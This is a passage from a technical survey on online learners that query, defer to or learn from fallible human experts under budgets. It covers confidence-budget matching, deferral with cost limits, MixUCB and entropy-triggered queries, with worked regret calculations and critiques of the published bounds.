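Under full feedback, the learner can also check each of the adviser's answers, because it sees all the losses after the round. After 100 questions, it can estimate an error rate of 10% to within about 6 percentage points, and it can stop asking if the rate is too high. Wrong answers don't distort the multiplicative weights updates either, because these depend only on the observed losses. Under bandit feedback, the learner can't compare the recommended action with the others, so it can't count the adviser's mistakes directly.

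### Matching questions to uncertainty

Random timing is good enough for best-action queries, but it ignores what the learner already knows. In *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021) base the decision to ask on the confidence width. The human here grades actions instead of recommending them. The learner acts in every round but sees the reward only if it asks, and it can ask at most B times. A recommendation service, for example, has reason to limit its requests for ratings because each one annoys the user.

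The learner chooses actions by the upper confidence bound rule and asks for a grade only if the chosen action's confidence width is above a threshold. For A actions and a budget of B questions, the threshold is of order √(A/B), so a learner with a larger budget asks at smaller widths. If the threshold did not depend on the budget, the learner could run out of questions too early or leave many unused.

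The rule never uses more than B grades, provided the constants in its threshold are chosen correctly. After n grades, an action's width is of order 1/√n, which falls below √(A/B) once n reaches about B/A. Each action therefore receives about B/A grades, and all A actions together receive about B.

As with UCB1, the loss in a round is at most the confidence width of the chosen action. In a round without a question, the width is below the threshold, so the learner loses at most about √(A/B), or T·√(A/B) over T rounds. The rounds with a question add the usual √(AT), which is no larger because B is at most T. For a fixed number of actions, the total loss with limited grading is therefore of order T/√B, and Efroni and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order.

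With two actions and 10,000 rounds, T·√(A/B) is 1,414 for 100 grades, 447 for 1,000 and 141 for 10,000. The learner has to quadruple the number of grades to halve its regret. If B stays fixed, regret grows linearly with T, as in the problem that Wei and colleagues study, so sublinear regret requires a budget that grows with T. A learner that gains one grade every ten rounds has about three times the regret of one that gains a grade every round. If the learner can have only the chosen language model's answer graded, Wei and colleagues' bound is larger by a factor of √K for K models.

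Random errors do less harm in grades than in recommendations. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1 and the human reports the wrong one 10% of the time, whatever the action. The difference between the average grades of two actions shrinks to 80% of the true difference. This raises the regret bound by 25%, by a simple calculation that Efroni and colleagues don't give. If 10% of recommendations were wrong, the errors could cancel the entire benefit of asking, because the learner follows each recommendation once and bears the full loss if it is wrong, whereas it averages the grades. Averaging doesn't help if the grader consistently favours a bad action.

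A simpler rule is to ask whenever the budget allows and otherwise repeat a randomly chosen earlier policy. Efroni and colleagues show that this greedy rule matches the regret of confidence-budget matching if situations arrive at random and nobody adjusts the budget in response to the learner. With only one situation, the learner loses nothing by using all its questions at the start.

The greedy rule, which spends each question as soon as it arrives, fails when the arrival of questions is correlated with the situations. In one counterexample, there are two situations, and the learner gains a question in about half of all rounds. An adversary presents the first situation whenever a question arrives and the second whenever none does. The greedy learner spends every question on the first situation and never learns about the second, so its regret over T rounds is at least T/4. A learner using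 confidence-budget matching stops asking about the first situation once it knows enough, saves questions for the second, and has regret of order √T.

The method also works for tasks with many steps. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward for every step of an episode. Efroni and colleagues prove that grading one step per episode gives the same order of regret, provided the agent chooses which step. With 100 steps per episode, this reduces grading by 99%.

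### Handing over the decision

In many organisations, the expert makes decisions rather than giving recommendations or grades. The learner chooses only whether to let a model handle a case or defer to the expert, whose decision is then final. Some older theory treats deferral as always producing the right answer or incurring a fixed penalty. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026) instead consider several experts who can make mistakes and whose availability changes. Under bandit feedback, their algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3) in general and √T under a low-noise condition. They also note that the person who takes over may do worse than the model would have.

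Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024), in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, add a spending limit. They treat deferral as a contextual bandit with two actions, the model and the human. The model is free, while the human costs between 0 and 1 per case, and the total cost over T rounds may not exceed B. The learner knows neither how good the human is nor, in general, what a consultation will cost, so it estimates both from a description of the case. As in the upper confidence bound rule, it uses optimistic estimates, with rewards at the top of what the data allow and costs at the bottom. It defers if the human's estimated reward exceeds the model's by more than

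(T/B) · γ · estimated cost

This expression is the benefit a consultation must bring to be worth using part of the budget. The factor T/B makes it high when the budget B is small relative to the number of rounds T. The number γ, between 0 and 1, rises after a round that uses more than B/T, the average the budget allows per round, and falls after a round that uses less.

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and a budget of 2,500, and each consultation uses 0.5 of the budget, so the learner can defer at most 5,000 times. At γ = 0.5, the learner defers only if it expects the human to do better by at least 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it almost never defers, and γ falls because the budget is going unused. At γ = 0.1, the required gain is 0.2. If the human is never that much better, γ keeps falling and the learner begins to defer for smaller gains. This rule directs a limited budget to the cases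 where the human adds most for the time spent. A human who is worse than the model gets few cases, however large the budget.

Reid and colleagues' regret bound is of order (OPT/B + 1)·d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features describing each case, T is the number of rounds, B is the budget, and OPT is the total reward of the best fixed deferral rule that keeps to the budget on average. The proof needs a budget larger than √d·T^(3/4). For 20 features and 10,000 rounds, this is about 4,500 if we ignore constants, or nearly half the budget needed if every case were deferred and each deferral used the maximum amount. The theorem therefore doesn't cover small budgets, where careful spending matters most.

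The algorithm can still work with a smaller budget than the condition requires. Its regret was sublinear in a simulation with 20 features, 50,000 rounds and a budget of 8,000 consultations, about half the required number. Reid and colleagues also compared it with a rule that had access to the model's expected reward for every case but no information about the human, and that deferred to the human whenever that reward was low. Their algorithm did significantly better than this rule when the human's strengths were unrelated to the model's, but not when the human was good exactly where the model was bad.

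They then used records of real human decisions. In one data set, 396 people each solved ten knapsack problems, choosing the most valuable set from 18 items without exceeding a weight limit. They had three minutes per problem and reached 89.5% of the best possible value on average. The "model" was a simple program that packs at most four items, in order of value per unit of weight. Its average performance was about the same as the people's, but it did well on different problems. The penalty for deferring to a person was the time that person had taken.

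With no limit on consultations, the algorithm earned clearly more than either the people or the program alone. Its regret grew roughly as T to the power 2/3, faster than the theory's √T. Reid and colleagues suggest this is because the noise in the rewards depended on the problem, which the theory rules out. When consultations were limited to a half or a quarter of T, regret was substantially higher because the learner had fewer chances to find out what people were good at.

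In the other data set, 145 people made 28,997 classifications of images distorted by noise. The hardest combination was a model that had not been trained on noisy images and a budget of a quarter of T. People often did better than this model, so the learner needed to defer to them as often as the budget allowed. But some people took far longer than most, and the learner couldn't predict who would, so it performed significantly worse than with a better model or a larger budget. In all these main experiments, the learner saw how the model would have done even in rounds when the learner deferred. With pure bandit feedback, it would also have to use some rounds to test the model.

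Instead of limiting the number of questions, one can charge the learner a fee for each. Efroni and colleagues object that a fee must be in the same units as the reward, and nobody knows how much annoyance to users equals one good recommendation. Where a fee makes sense, it gives the learner a simple cut-off. In the setting of Montreuil and colleagues, with squared error as the loss, a learner whose own prediction is never off by more than 3 degrees should never ask when the fee is above 9. On four test streams, their method, which corrects the answers it receives, had a lower total of errors and fees than seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

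### A budget for training instead of use

DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, object to treating deferral as a bandit problem. Reid and colleagues have one expert and assume that performance follows a generalised linear model, a weighted sum of the case's features passed through a fixed curve. DeSalvo and colleagues consider this too restrictive in practice and say that it is hard to extend to several experts. Reid and colleagues expect that extension to be natural, since the bandit algorithm they adapted already handles many actions. DeSalvo and colleagues' deeper objection is that the usual definitions of regret don't properly weigh the two benefits of an expert's answer, which decides the current case and improves later decisions.

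Their alternative limits the questions during training. They aim to learn, from examples with known correct labels, a rule that sends each new case to the right expert. The standard method asks every expert about every example. Theirs keeps a set of candidate rules and drops those whose estimated error is clearly above the lowest. For each example, it picks one expert at random and asks that expert with a probability equal to the largest disagreement among the remaining rules about the expert's score. If the rules agree, the answer would not help to choose between them, so the algorithm seldom asks. When it does ask, it divides the result by the probability of asking, as Kale's algorithm does.

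If some candidate rule is perfect, the expected number of questions is at most of order √T for T examples, and a sharper analysis lowers this bound to logarithmic in T. With five experts and 10,000 examples, the standard method asks every expert about every example and needs 50,000 answers. √T is 100 in this case, although the bound also contains constants and logarithms. In experiments, the algorithm matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the questions. Part of this saving comes from asking at most one expert per example, which by itself cuts the questions to 50% with two experts and 20% with five.

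The guarantee on the number of questions assumes that, for every example, at least one expert is right. DeSalvo and colleagues suggest meeting this condition by adding more varied experts, but a panel of physicians who share a misconception would violate it. The budget also applies only during training. Afterward, the routing rule may send any number of cases to the same person, so a hospital whose specialists can see only 50 patients a day would still need a limit like Reid and colleagues'.

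## A contextual bandit that asks when it is too uncertain

A budget limits how often a learner can ask an expert, but not how bad its own decisions can be. A hospital may prefer a learner that treats a patient by itself only when its choice is sure to be close to the best, and otherwise asks a physician, however often that is. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) presents a contextual bandit algorithm that works this way.

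In each round, the learner sees a situation and calculates, for each action, the highest and lowest average reward consistent with the data so far. It prefers the action with the highest upper value, as in the upper confidence bound rule. If the range between that action's two values is at least as wide as a threshold D, the expert chooses the action. Otherwise, the learner takes its preferred action and observes the reward. Efroni and colleagues also compare the width with a threshold, but their learner asks only for a grade, whereas here the expert's action replaces the learner's.

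The width can be large even when the decision is easy. If the preferred action is worth between 0.6 and 0.9 and every other action is worth less than 0.5, a learner with D = 0.2 asks, although no answer could change which action is best. SAGE, the algorithm in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, asks only if its uncertainty is large enough to change its choice. Other algorithms ask when the entropy of their predictions is high. A threshold on the width has the advantage of limiting the loss from every decision the learner makes alone.

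### Three kinds of answer and two confidence sets

Su and colleagues allow three kinds of feedback. With action-only feedback, the expert takes an action and the learner sees the action but not its reward. For example, a doctor who takes over a case may never report the outcome. With action-and-reward feedback, the learner also sees the reward, as when a human operator guides a robot arm and the robot detects whether it has picked up the object. With all-rewards feedback, the expert predicts the reward of every action and the learner takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Su and colleagues assume that the expert is Boltzmann-rational in the first two cases and makes predictions that are right on average in the third.

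Rewards and the expert's choices are different kinds of evidence, so the learner keeps a separate set of plausible reward functions for each. For the rewards, it fits a function to those it has seen and keeps every function whose predictions are close to the fitted function's. It does the same for the choices using logistic regression, which finds the rewards that would make those choices most likely. The true function should be in both sets, so the learner calculates its widths from the functions they share.

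Suppose the rewards seen so far put treatment A between 0.6 and 0.7 and treatment B, which the learner has rarely tried, between 0.2 and 0.9. From these rewards alone, the learner would prefer B, whose range is 0.7 wide, and would have to ask. If the expert's choices show that B is worth between 0.1 and 0.3 less than A, then B lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The learner now prefers A, whose range is 0.1 wide, and can act without asking.

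### What the learner can guarantee

If both sets contain the true function, any action the learner takes by itself is at most D worse than the best one. As with UCB1, the shortfall is at most the chosen action's confidence width, which is below D whenever the learner acts alone. This bound is relative to the best action, so it does not rule out catastrophe.

The limit doesn't apply to the expert. For a Boltzmann-rational expert with rationality number β, Su and colleagues bound the expected shortfall per question by

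c = R(K − 1) / (exp(βR) + K − 1)

where K is the number of actions and R the largest reward. This is the shortfall when one action has reward R and all the others have reward 0. With three actions, R = 1 and β = 1, c is 0.42. In that case the expert picks a worthless action in 42% of the rounds. A learner with D = 0.1 refuses to risk a loss of 0.1 and hands the decision to someone who may lose four times as much on average. The threshold therefore makes the learner's own actions safer, but it makes the whole system safer only if the expert is good enough.

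The third result limits the number of questions over T rounds to order d² log T / D². The average reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of d features, with weights the learner doesn't know. Widths shrink as one over the square root of the number of observations, so a single feature needs about 1/D² observations before the width falls below D. The limit grows with d because there are more features to learn and the confidence set must be larger. With a fixed threshold, the learner asks in a smaller share of rounds as T grows.

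### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold makes the learner ask more often and pay more for the expert's errors, while a high one allows it larger errors of its own. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the questions cost c·d²/D² and the learner's own decisions cost at most D·T. The two are equal when D is the cube root of c·d²/T, and the regret is then of order

(c·d²·T²)^(1/3)

For five features, 10,000 rounds and the expert with c = 0.42, the best threshold is about 0.10 and the bound is about 1,020. LinUCB, the standard learner for such problems, never asks and has regret of order d√T, or 500, so asking this expert roughly doubles the bound. With the logarithm included, the limit on questions at this threshold is about 22,000. That is more than the number of rounds, so the theorem doesn't rule out asking every time, which would lose up to 4,240.

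The bound equals (cT)^(1/3) · (d√T)^(2/3), where cT is the loss from always letting the expert decide and d√T is the loss from learning alone. It is therefore a weighted geometric mean of the two losses and always lies between them, so it never shows that mixing the expert's decisions with the learner's own is better than the better of these two policies.

Another bound of Su and colleagues allows a more favourable estimate for mediocre experts. The calculation above charges the learner D for every round it acts alone, but the learner goes on learning from the rewards in those rounds. Its total loss in them is of order d√T up to logarithms, provided one corrects a slip in the printed bound, which contains the size of the confidence set where the proof needs only its square root. The full regret is then about d√T plus c for each question. For the expert with c = 0.42, the two ways of counting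 give these totals:

| Threshold D | Questions | Loss from the expert's errors | Total if each round alone costs D | Total if the learner keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 1,060 | 2,060 | 1,560 |
| 0.2 | 625 | 265 | 2,265 | 765 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 42 | 5,042 | 542 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 11 | 10,011 | 511 |

By the second count, a learner with a poor expert should set a high threshold and ask little. For a fixed threshold, the number of questions grows only as log T, so regret grows roughly as √T and the learner still approaches the best achievable performance. But this total is never below 500, the bound for learning alone. Su and colleagues prove that asking limits the learner's own errors and adds only a limited amount of regret.

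### How good the expert has to be

With the threshold that balances the two losses, the bound is no worse than for learning alone only if c is at most about d/√T. With five features, this limit is about 0.05 for 10,000 rounds and 0.005 for a million. It is stricter in longer runs because a learner with more time to learn gains less from advice. Any fee the expert charges, or annoyance that asking causes users, also counts towards c.

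Su and colleagues' formula is too optimistic for good experts. In it, c falls to 0.05 at a rationality number of about 3.6, but the proof assumes that the worst case is always one excellent action among worthless ones. This holds for a nearly random expert, but a fairly rational expert rarely makes so large an error and loses more when the alternatives are only moderately worse. If three actions have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.6, an expert with β = 3.6 picks one of the inferior actions 32% of the time and loses 0.13 on average, compared with the formula's 0.05.

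For three actions with rewards between 0 and 1, the printed formula is correct up to β of about 1.46. Above that, the largest possible shortfall is 0.463/β, which falls much more slowly than an exponential. Proofs from reinforcement learning agree with this. *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning* (2024) contains a general limit of ln K / β, which is 0.31 here, and Song, Parr and Carin (2018), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, prove one that falls roughly as 1/(β + 2). With the corrected values of c, the regret bound for the example becomes:

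| Rationality number | c by the printed formula | Largest possible c | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1,186 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1,020 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 833 |
| 3.6 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 685 |
| 6.9 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 552 |
| 9.3 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 499 |

Asking the expert therefore breaks even at a rationality number β of about 9.3 instead of 3.6. When two options differ by 0.2, an expert with β = 3.6 picks the better one 67% of the time, and an expert with β = 9.3 picks it 87% of the time. An expert who picks it 80% of the time has β = 6.9, which is below break-even. These figures are for the worst case. An expert whose options are usually either nearly equal or far apart loses less than c and may be worth asking at a lower β.

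### Four experiments without a human expert

Su and colleagues tested the algorithm in four settings of about 300 rounds, with five runs each. They compared it with LinUCB and with the best linear rules in hindsight, one fitted to rewards and the other to the choice of action. Instead of intersecting two confidence sets, they used a single set fitted to both kinds of data, which is easier to compute, and they picked its size and the threshold by hand. No person took part. For action-only and action-and-reward feedback, the settings were as follows:

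| Setting | Actions | Unknown weights d | Threshold | Source of the expert's choices | d/√T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3 | 6 | 0.75 | Simulation with β = 1 | 0.35 |
| Robot feeding | 6 | 30 | 0.5 | Simulation with β = 1 | 1.7 |
| Heart disease | 2 | 12 | 0.625 | True diagnosis | 0.69 |
| MedNIST | 6 | 36 | 0.625 | True label | 2.1 |

In the synthetic setting, two random numbers described each situation, and the rewards really were weighted sums of them plus noise. The learner with all-rewards feedback, whose simulated expert gave the exact average rewards, earned more than LinUCB and about as much as the best linear rules. The action-only and action-and-reward learners both earned less than LinUCB. The action-only learner stopped asking after about 100 rounds, and the action-and-reward learner after fewer than 30. After that, both earned about as much per round as the all-rewards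 learner. Su and colleagues conclude that the action-only learner did badly overall because the expert's choices were poor, not because it failed to learn from them.

This result is consistent with the break-even rule. Rewards in this setting had no upper limit, so an expert with β = 1 can lose up to 0.46 per question on average, above the break-even level of 0.35. However, the bounds are too rough to predict the outcome of a 300-round experiment. Asking did have one benefit. LinUCB's average reward was very low or negative early on, and none of the three learners that asked had such a poor average in the rounds where they acted alone.

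The robot experiment used data on a robot arm that picks up bites of food with a fork. The learner saw features from a picture of the food, chose one of six orientations for the fork, and earned 1 if the attempt succeeded. Su and colleagues simulated the expert from the measured success rates. Because these rates lie between 0 and 1, β = 1 makes the expert very unreliable. Even if one orientation always worked and the others never did, the expert would pick it only 35% of the time. Still, the learners that followed this expert performed well. With 30 weights to estimate in 300 rounds, a learner alone learns so slowly that even bad advice may not hurt, and the break-even level of 1.7 is higher than any possible loss.

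LinUCB was also at a disadvantage in this setting because it predicts rewards with a linear formula, and the success rates were not weighted sums of the features. An algorithm that learns which action the expert picks can still do well. Part of the advantage of asking may therefore come from the kind of data the learner received.

The two medical data sets are weaker evidence about fallible experts because the expert always gave the correct answer. Su and colleagues had no average rewards from which to simulate a fallible one. One data set has records of 297 patients whom the learner must classify as having heart disease or not. The other, MedNIST, has medical images in six classes, such as chest X-rays and head scans, and they used 20 images from each class. The learner earned 1 for a correct classification and 0 for a wrong one. On the heart data, the action-only learner earned more than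 the best linear classifier in hindsight, but it received the correct diagnosis whenever it asked.

On MedNIST, the best linear formula for rewards earned only 10% as much as the best linear classifier. In the three settings with real data, the learner with all-rewards feedback received the most information but did worse than the other two, because it had to fit that information with the wrong formula. When the learners stopped asking, their performance fluctuated, then settled within about 100 rounds. Some of this fluctuation may be noise from averaging over few rounds. But the guarantee that the learner's own actions are within D of the best doesn't hold in these settings, because it requires the linear formula to be correct.

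### What the expert's choices can reveal

The guarantees also require that the set built from the expert's choices contains the true rewards and shrinks as answers arrive. Su and colleagues assume that the set's size is of order d log T, however rational the expert is. This assumption fails in three ways.

A Boltzmann-rational expert's choices depend only on the differences between rewards. The expert chooses the same way whether two treatments work for 90% and 70% of patients or for 50% and 30%. A learner that sees only the choices can't tell these cases apart, so its confidence width for the better treatment stays at 0.4 or more. With D = 0.2, a learner with action-only feedback would never stop asking and would lose up to c per round indefinitely. The learners in the experiments did stop, because the combined set treats each choice as if it also measured the chosen action's reward. Su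 and colleagues write that observing the outcome of the expert's action is "not so important", but here it is essential unless the learner knows some action's reward in advance.

Even for differences, the amount of information depends on the expert's rationality. Su and colleagues take the set from *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, where its size includes the terms 1/λ and 1/λ². Here λ measures the minimum sensitivity of the expert's probabilities to changes in the rewards. For a Boltzmann-rational expert with β near zero, λ is proportional to β, so the 1/λ² term is about 100 times larger at β = 0.1 than at β = 1. The appendix to *MixUCB* omits λ, so its limit on the number of questions stays finite as β approaches zero, when it should grow without bound.

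Suppose two actions differ by 0.5 and the learner wants to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.05. By a standard calculation, it needs about 250 answers from an expert with β = 3.6, about 1,700 at β = 1 and about 160,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0, no number of answers is enough. The number also rises for very good experts, to about 1.5 million at β = 30, because the answers of an expert who almost always picks the better action reveal little about how much better it is. Asking such an expert adds little regret, but the learner may keep asking indefinitely.

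At β = 0, the expert chooses at random, so a learner with action-only feedback learns nothing from the expert's choices. A correct confidence set therefore never shrinks, and the learner asks in every round. In the example with three actions, it can lose 0.67 each time, or about 6,670 over 10,000 rounds, while the printed theorem gives a regret bound of 1,186. Its regret is linear. With action-and-reward feedback, the same expert is much less harmful because the random actions serve as crude exploration. The learner can narrow its estimates from the rewards and then stop asking.

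The learner must also know the rationality number β, because logistic regression estimates only the product of β and the rewards. If the learner assumes β = 1 and the expert's true value is 0.1, it will estimate a reward difference of 0.5 as 0.05. It may then stop asking because it is sure that the two actions are almost equally good. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating rationality does more harm than underestimating it. A learner that overestimates it treats mistakes as strong evidence and becomes too confident. They recommend first estimating β by asking people to make choices for a known goal. In their simulations, 20 such choices were enough for the learner to do about as well as one that knew the true value.

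### When the expert is biased

The Boltzmann model allows for random errors, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a person who fitted it perfectly would have to know the true rewards exactly. Horter and colleagues likewise object that a fixed β treats every error as noise of the same kind. If a physician wrongly believes that a drug works well, their choices centre on a false value for the drug, and observing more of them only makes the learner more certain of that value.

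Suppose treatment A has an average reward of 0.7 and treatment B 0.5, but the physician chooses as if B were worth 0.8. After many answers, the choice set contains only functions in which B is about 0.1 better than A. If the learner has action-only feedback and begins to act alone, it chooses B and receives rewards of about 0.5. These rewards are consistent with the physician's choices, because the learner can conclude that A is worth 0.4. It therefore never tries A and loses 0.2 in every round, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds, even if its threshold is 0.1.

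Action-and-reward feedback can expose the error. A physician with β = 5 would still choose A in 38% of the rounds, and the learner would see that A earns about 0.7. The two confidence sets would then have no function in common. The algorithm has no rule for this case, but a learner could treat it as a sign of the error and rely on the rewards alone.

How far a bias shifts the estimated rewards depends on its form. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, a learner can infer badly wrong rewards even from a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model. Their construction alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. If the probability of each choice depends smoothly enough on the rewards, a small bias causes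 a limited error, because the expected squared error in the reward weights is at most proportional to the distance between the model and the person's real behaviour. More answers shrink the confidence set but not this error, so the set eventually excludes the true rewards unless the learner widens it to allow for the bias.

In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that a person was Boltzmann-rational did far more harm than the irrationality itself, which sometimes helped a learner that knew its form. Ghosal and colleagues were more optimistic about the Boltzmann model, finding that fitting its β improved reward estimates even when people had systematic biases. In the two-treatment example, a lower β would keep the learner asking for longer, but it couldn't correct the ranking.

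## How learning suffers as advice gets worse

Su and colleagues simulated at most one level of imperfect expertise in each setting. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain varied the level in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025), and reported results for simulated experts who were 20% to 90% accurate.

### Asking when the policy is undecided

Their learner is a contextual bandit whose policy gives every action a probability. It asks the expert when the entropy of these probabilities is above a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. If π(a) is the probability of action a in the current situation, the entropy is

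H = −Σ π(a) · log π(a)

where the sum runs over all actions. With natural logarithms, a policy that chooses evenly among four actions has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. If it picks one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its entropy is 0.17.

Entropy depends only on how evenly the learner divides its choices among actions, whereas the confidence width that Su and colleagues use as a trigger depends on how much the learner knows about the rewards. A learner that knows two actions are equally good may choose between them at random and then keep asking for no benefit. A learner that is wrongly sure of a bad action has low entropy and doesn't ask.

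Seraj and colleagues tested the method on three collections of labelled items. The learner picks one label for each item and earns 1 if it is one of the item's correct labels and 0 otherwise. The first two columns of figures below come from *The Extreme Classification Repository* (Bhatia, Dahiya and colleagues, 2016), and the highest possible entropy follows from the number of labels. The last two columns show the share of training rounds in which the learner asked for advice, under each of the two ways of using advice that Seraj and colleagues compared.

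| Data set | Labels | Correct labels per item | Highest possible entropy | Thresholds tried | Asked, recommendations | Asked, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Mill | 101 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 1.5 to 7.0 | 0.60% | 0.58% |
| Bibtex | 159 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 2.5 to 9.0 | 2.62% | 1.76% |
| Delicious | 983 | 19.0 | 6.9 | 1.5 to 9.0 | 6.35% | 7.84% |

If entropy is measured with natural logarithms, no policy's entropy can reach the highest thresholds, so a learner with such a threshold never asks the expert. This partly explains why Seraj and colleagues found that the expert's accuracy mattered little at high thresholds. Low thresholds can make a learner ask when it doesn't need to. On Delicious, a learner that chose evenly among an item's 19 correct labels would never make a mistake, but its entropy would be 2.9, so with a threshold of 2.5 it would ask about that item every time.

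*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead measures uncertainty about which action is optimal. Its method uses both human feedback and experience to estimate the probability that each action is optimal, and requests feedback where this uncertainty is highest. It replaces the usual entropy formula, which doesn't suit this purpose, with another.

### Taking the recommended action or penalising others

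Seraj and colleagues compared two ways of using the expert's answer. In one, called action recommendation, the learner always takes the action the expert names. The expert names a correct label with probability q and a random one otherwise. On Bibtex, a random label is correct only 1.5% of the time.

With reward penalties, the learner takes its own action and, if the expert did not recommend it, subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward before learning from the round. The expert penalises wrongly with probability 1 − q.

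A wrong recommendation loses the learner that round's reward, but the learner still sees the true reward of the action it took. A wrong penalty leaves the round's true reward unchanged but distorts what the learner learns. The size of the penalty therefore sets how much the learner trusts the expert. Suppose a correct label earns 1 and a wrong one 0 before penalties, and the expert penalises a wrong label with probability q and a correct one with probability 1 − q. If q is 0.2 and the penalty is 1, a correct label earns 0.2 on average in rounds where the learner asks the expert, and a wrong one earns −0.2, so the learner still prefers the correct label. If the penalty is 2, the averages are −0.6 and −0.4, and the learner comes to prefer the wrong label. This reversal happens when the penalty exceeds 1/(1 − 2q), which is 1.67 here. If the expert is right at least half the time, no penalty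 causes it.

### Better experts and worse learners

The expert helped only during training, and Seraj and colleagues then scored the choices that the learner made by itself. Their results show how well a learner learned from an expert, but not how much it lost by following that expert during training. These are the average rewards for two of the learners they tested, PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and the older and simpler REINFORCE:

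| Learner and data set | Use of advice | Expert 30% accurate | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Bibtex | Recommendations | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| PPO, Bibtex | Penalties | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| PPO, Delicious | Recommendations | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| PPO, Delicious | Penalties | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| PPO, Media Mill | Recommendations | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
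| PPO, Media Mill | Penalties | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| REINFORCE, Media Mill | Recommendations | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| REINFORCE, Media Mill | Penalties | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

REINFORCE on Media Mill is the only case here in which learning clearly suffers as recommendations get worse. With penalties, REINFORCE did equally well there however accurate the recommendations were. PPO on Media Mill was also unaffected, perhaps because it queried the expert in fewer than 1% of rounds. On Bibtex, PPO did worse as the recommendations became more accurate.

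Seraj and colleagues attribute this last result to exploration. They argue that a learner that always accepts good recommendations only exploits what the expert knows, while random recommendations make it try more actions. But this doesn't fit the results for REINFORCE on Media Mill, or for PPO on Delicious, where PPO did worst with experts of middling accuracy. Random labels are also an inefficient way to explore, since on Bibtex it takes about 66 of them on average to find a correct one. Some of the pattern may be chance, because each setting had only five runs. The threshold may also matter, because Seraj and colleagues picked it based on its results. If they did so separately for each level of expert accuracy, a learner with a bad expert could have received a threshold at which it seldom asked for advice.

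Both uses of advice did better than EE-Net, a neural network bandit that never queries an expert, and TAMER, a framework for learning from a human trainer. But Seraj and colleagues made this comparison using the expert accuracy that gave the lowest regret. On Delicious, PPO with penalties had its lowest regret, 101, with an expert who was right 20% of the time, compared with 140 for one who was right 80% of the time. So the comparison doesn't show how well the method works when the expert's accuracy is unknown.

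They recommend following the expert's actions when the expert is highly accurate, but their regret figures offer little support for this. At 80% accuracy, regret on Delicious was 137 with recommendations and 140 with penalties. On Bibtex, it was 121.8 with recommendations and 121.5 with penalties.

### A regret bound that grows too slowly

Seraj and colleagues also state a regret bound for their method. If the learner asks in a share p of T rounds, has A actions to choose from, and consults an expert with accuracy q, the bound is of order

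√((1 − p) · T · A · log T) + p · T · (1 − q) / (1 − q + log T)

The first term covers the rounds without a question, and the second covers the rounds with one. Seraj and colleagues state the second term without deriving it, and it cannot be right when p and q are constant.

Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.7 and T is 10,000. The learner asks 2,000 times, and the expert answers at random about 600 times. With many labels, nearly all of those random answers are wrong. The learner follows every answer, so it loses almost 600. The second term, however, is 600 / (0.3 + 9.2), or about 63.

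A bound of this kind leaves out a constant factor, so the gap at a single value of T proves nothing. But the factor needed to close the gap grows with T, from 9.5 at 10,000 rounds to 14.1 at a million. For the 159 labels of Bibtex, with all constants set to 1, the figures are:

| Rounds | Random recommendations followed | Second term of the bound | Whole bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 8 | 946 |
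| 10,000 | 600 | 63 | 3,486 |
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 508 | 12,609 |
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 4,251 | 46,171 |

In short runs, the bound's first term is large enough to hide the error. But the learner's actual regret grows linearly while the bound grows sublinearly, so after a million rounds the loss from random recommendations alone is greater than the whole bound.

Regret can be sublinear only if the number of wrong recommendations the learner follows grows more slowly than T. This happens if the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question falls towards zero. For example, a learner that asks in round t with probability 1/√t asks about 200 questions in 10,000 rounds and 2,000 in a million. An expert with q = 0.7 answers about 60 of the 200 at random, and about 600 of the 2,000. Regret could also be sublinear if the expert's accuracy rose towards 100%, or if the learner gradually stopped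 following the answers.

Ji, He and Gu (2024) give an algorithm that asks questions in a share of rounds that falls in this way. It asks people which of two options they prefer. If d features describe the options and the best option is better than the others by at least Δ, the number of questions is of order d²/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. For five features and a gap of 0.2, d²/Δ² is 625, which is about 6% of 10,000 rounds and 0.06% of a million.

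An entropy threshold can have the same effect if the policy becomes decisive in nearly every situation. But the Delicious example shows that even a perfect learner need not become decisive when several actions are equally good.

### Merging uncertain advice into a policy

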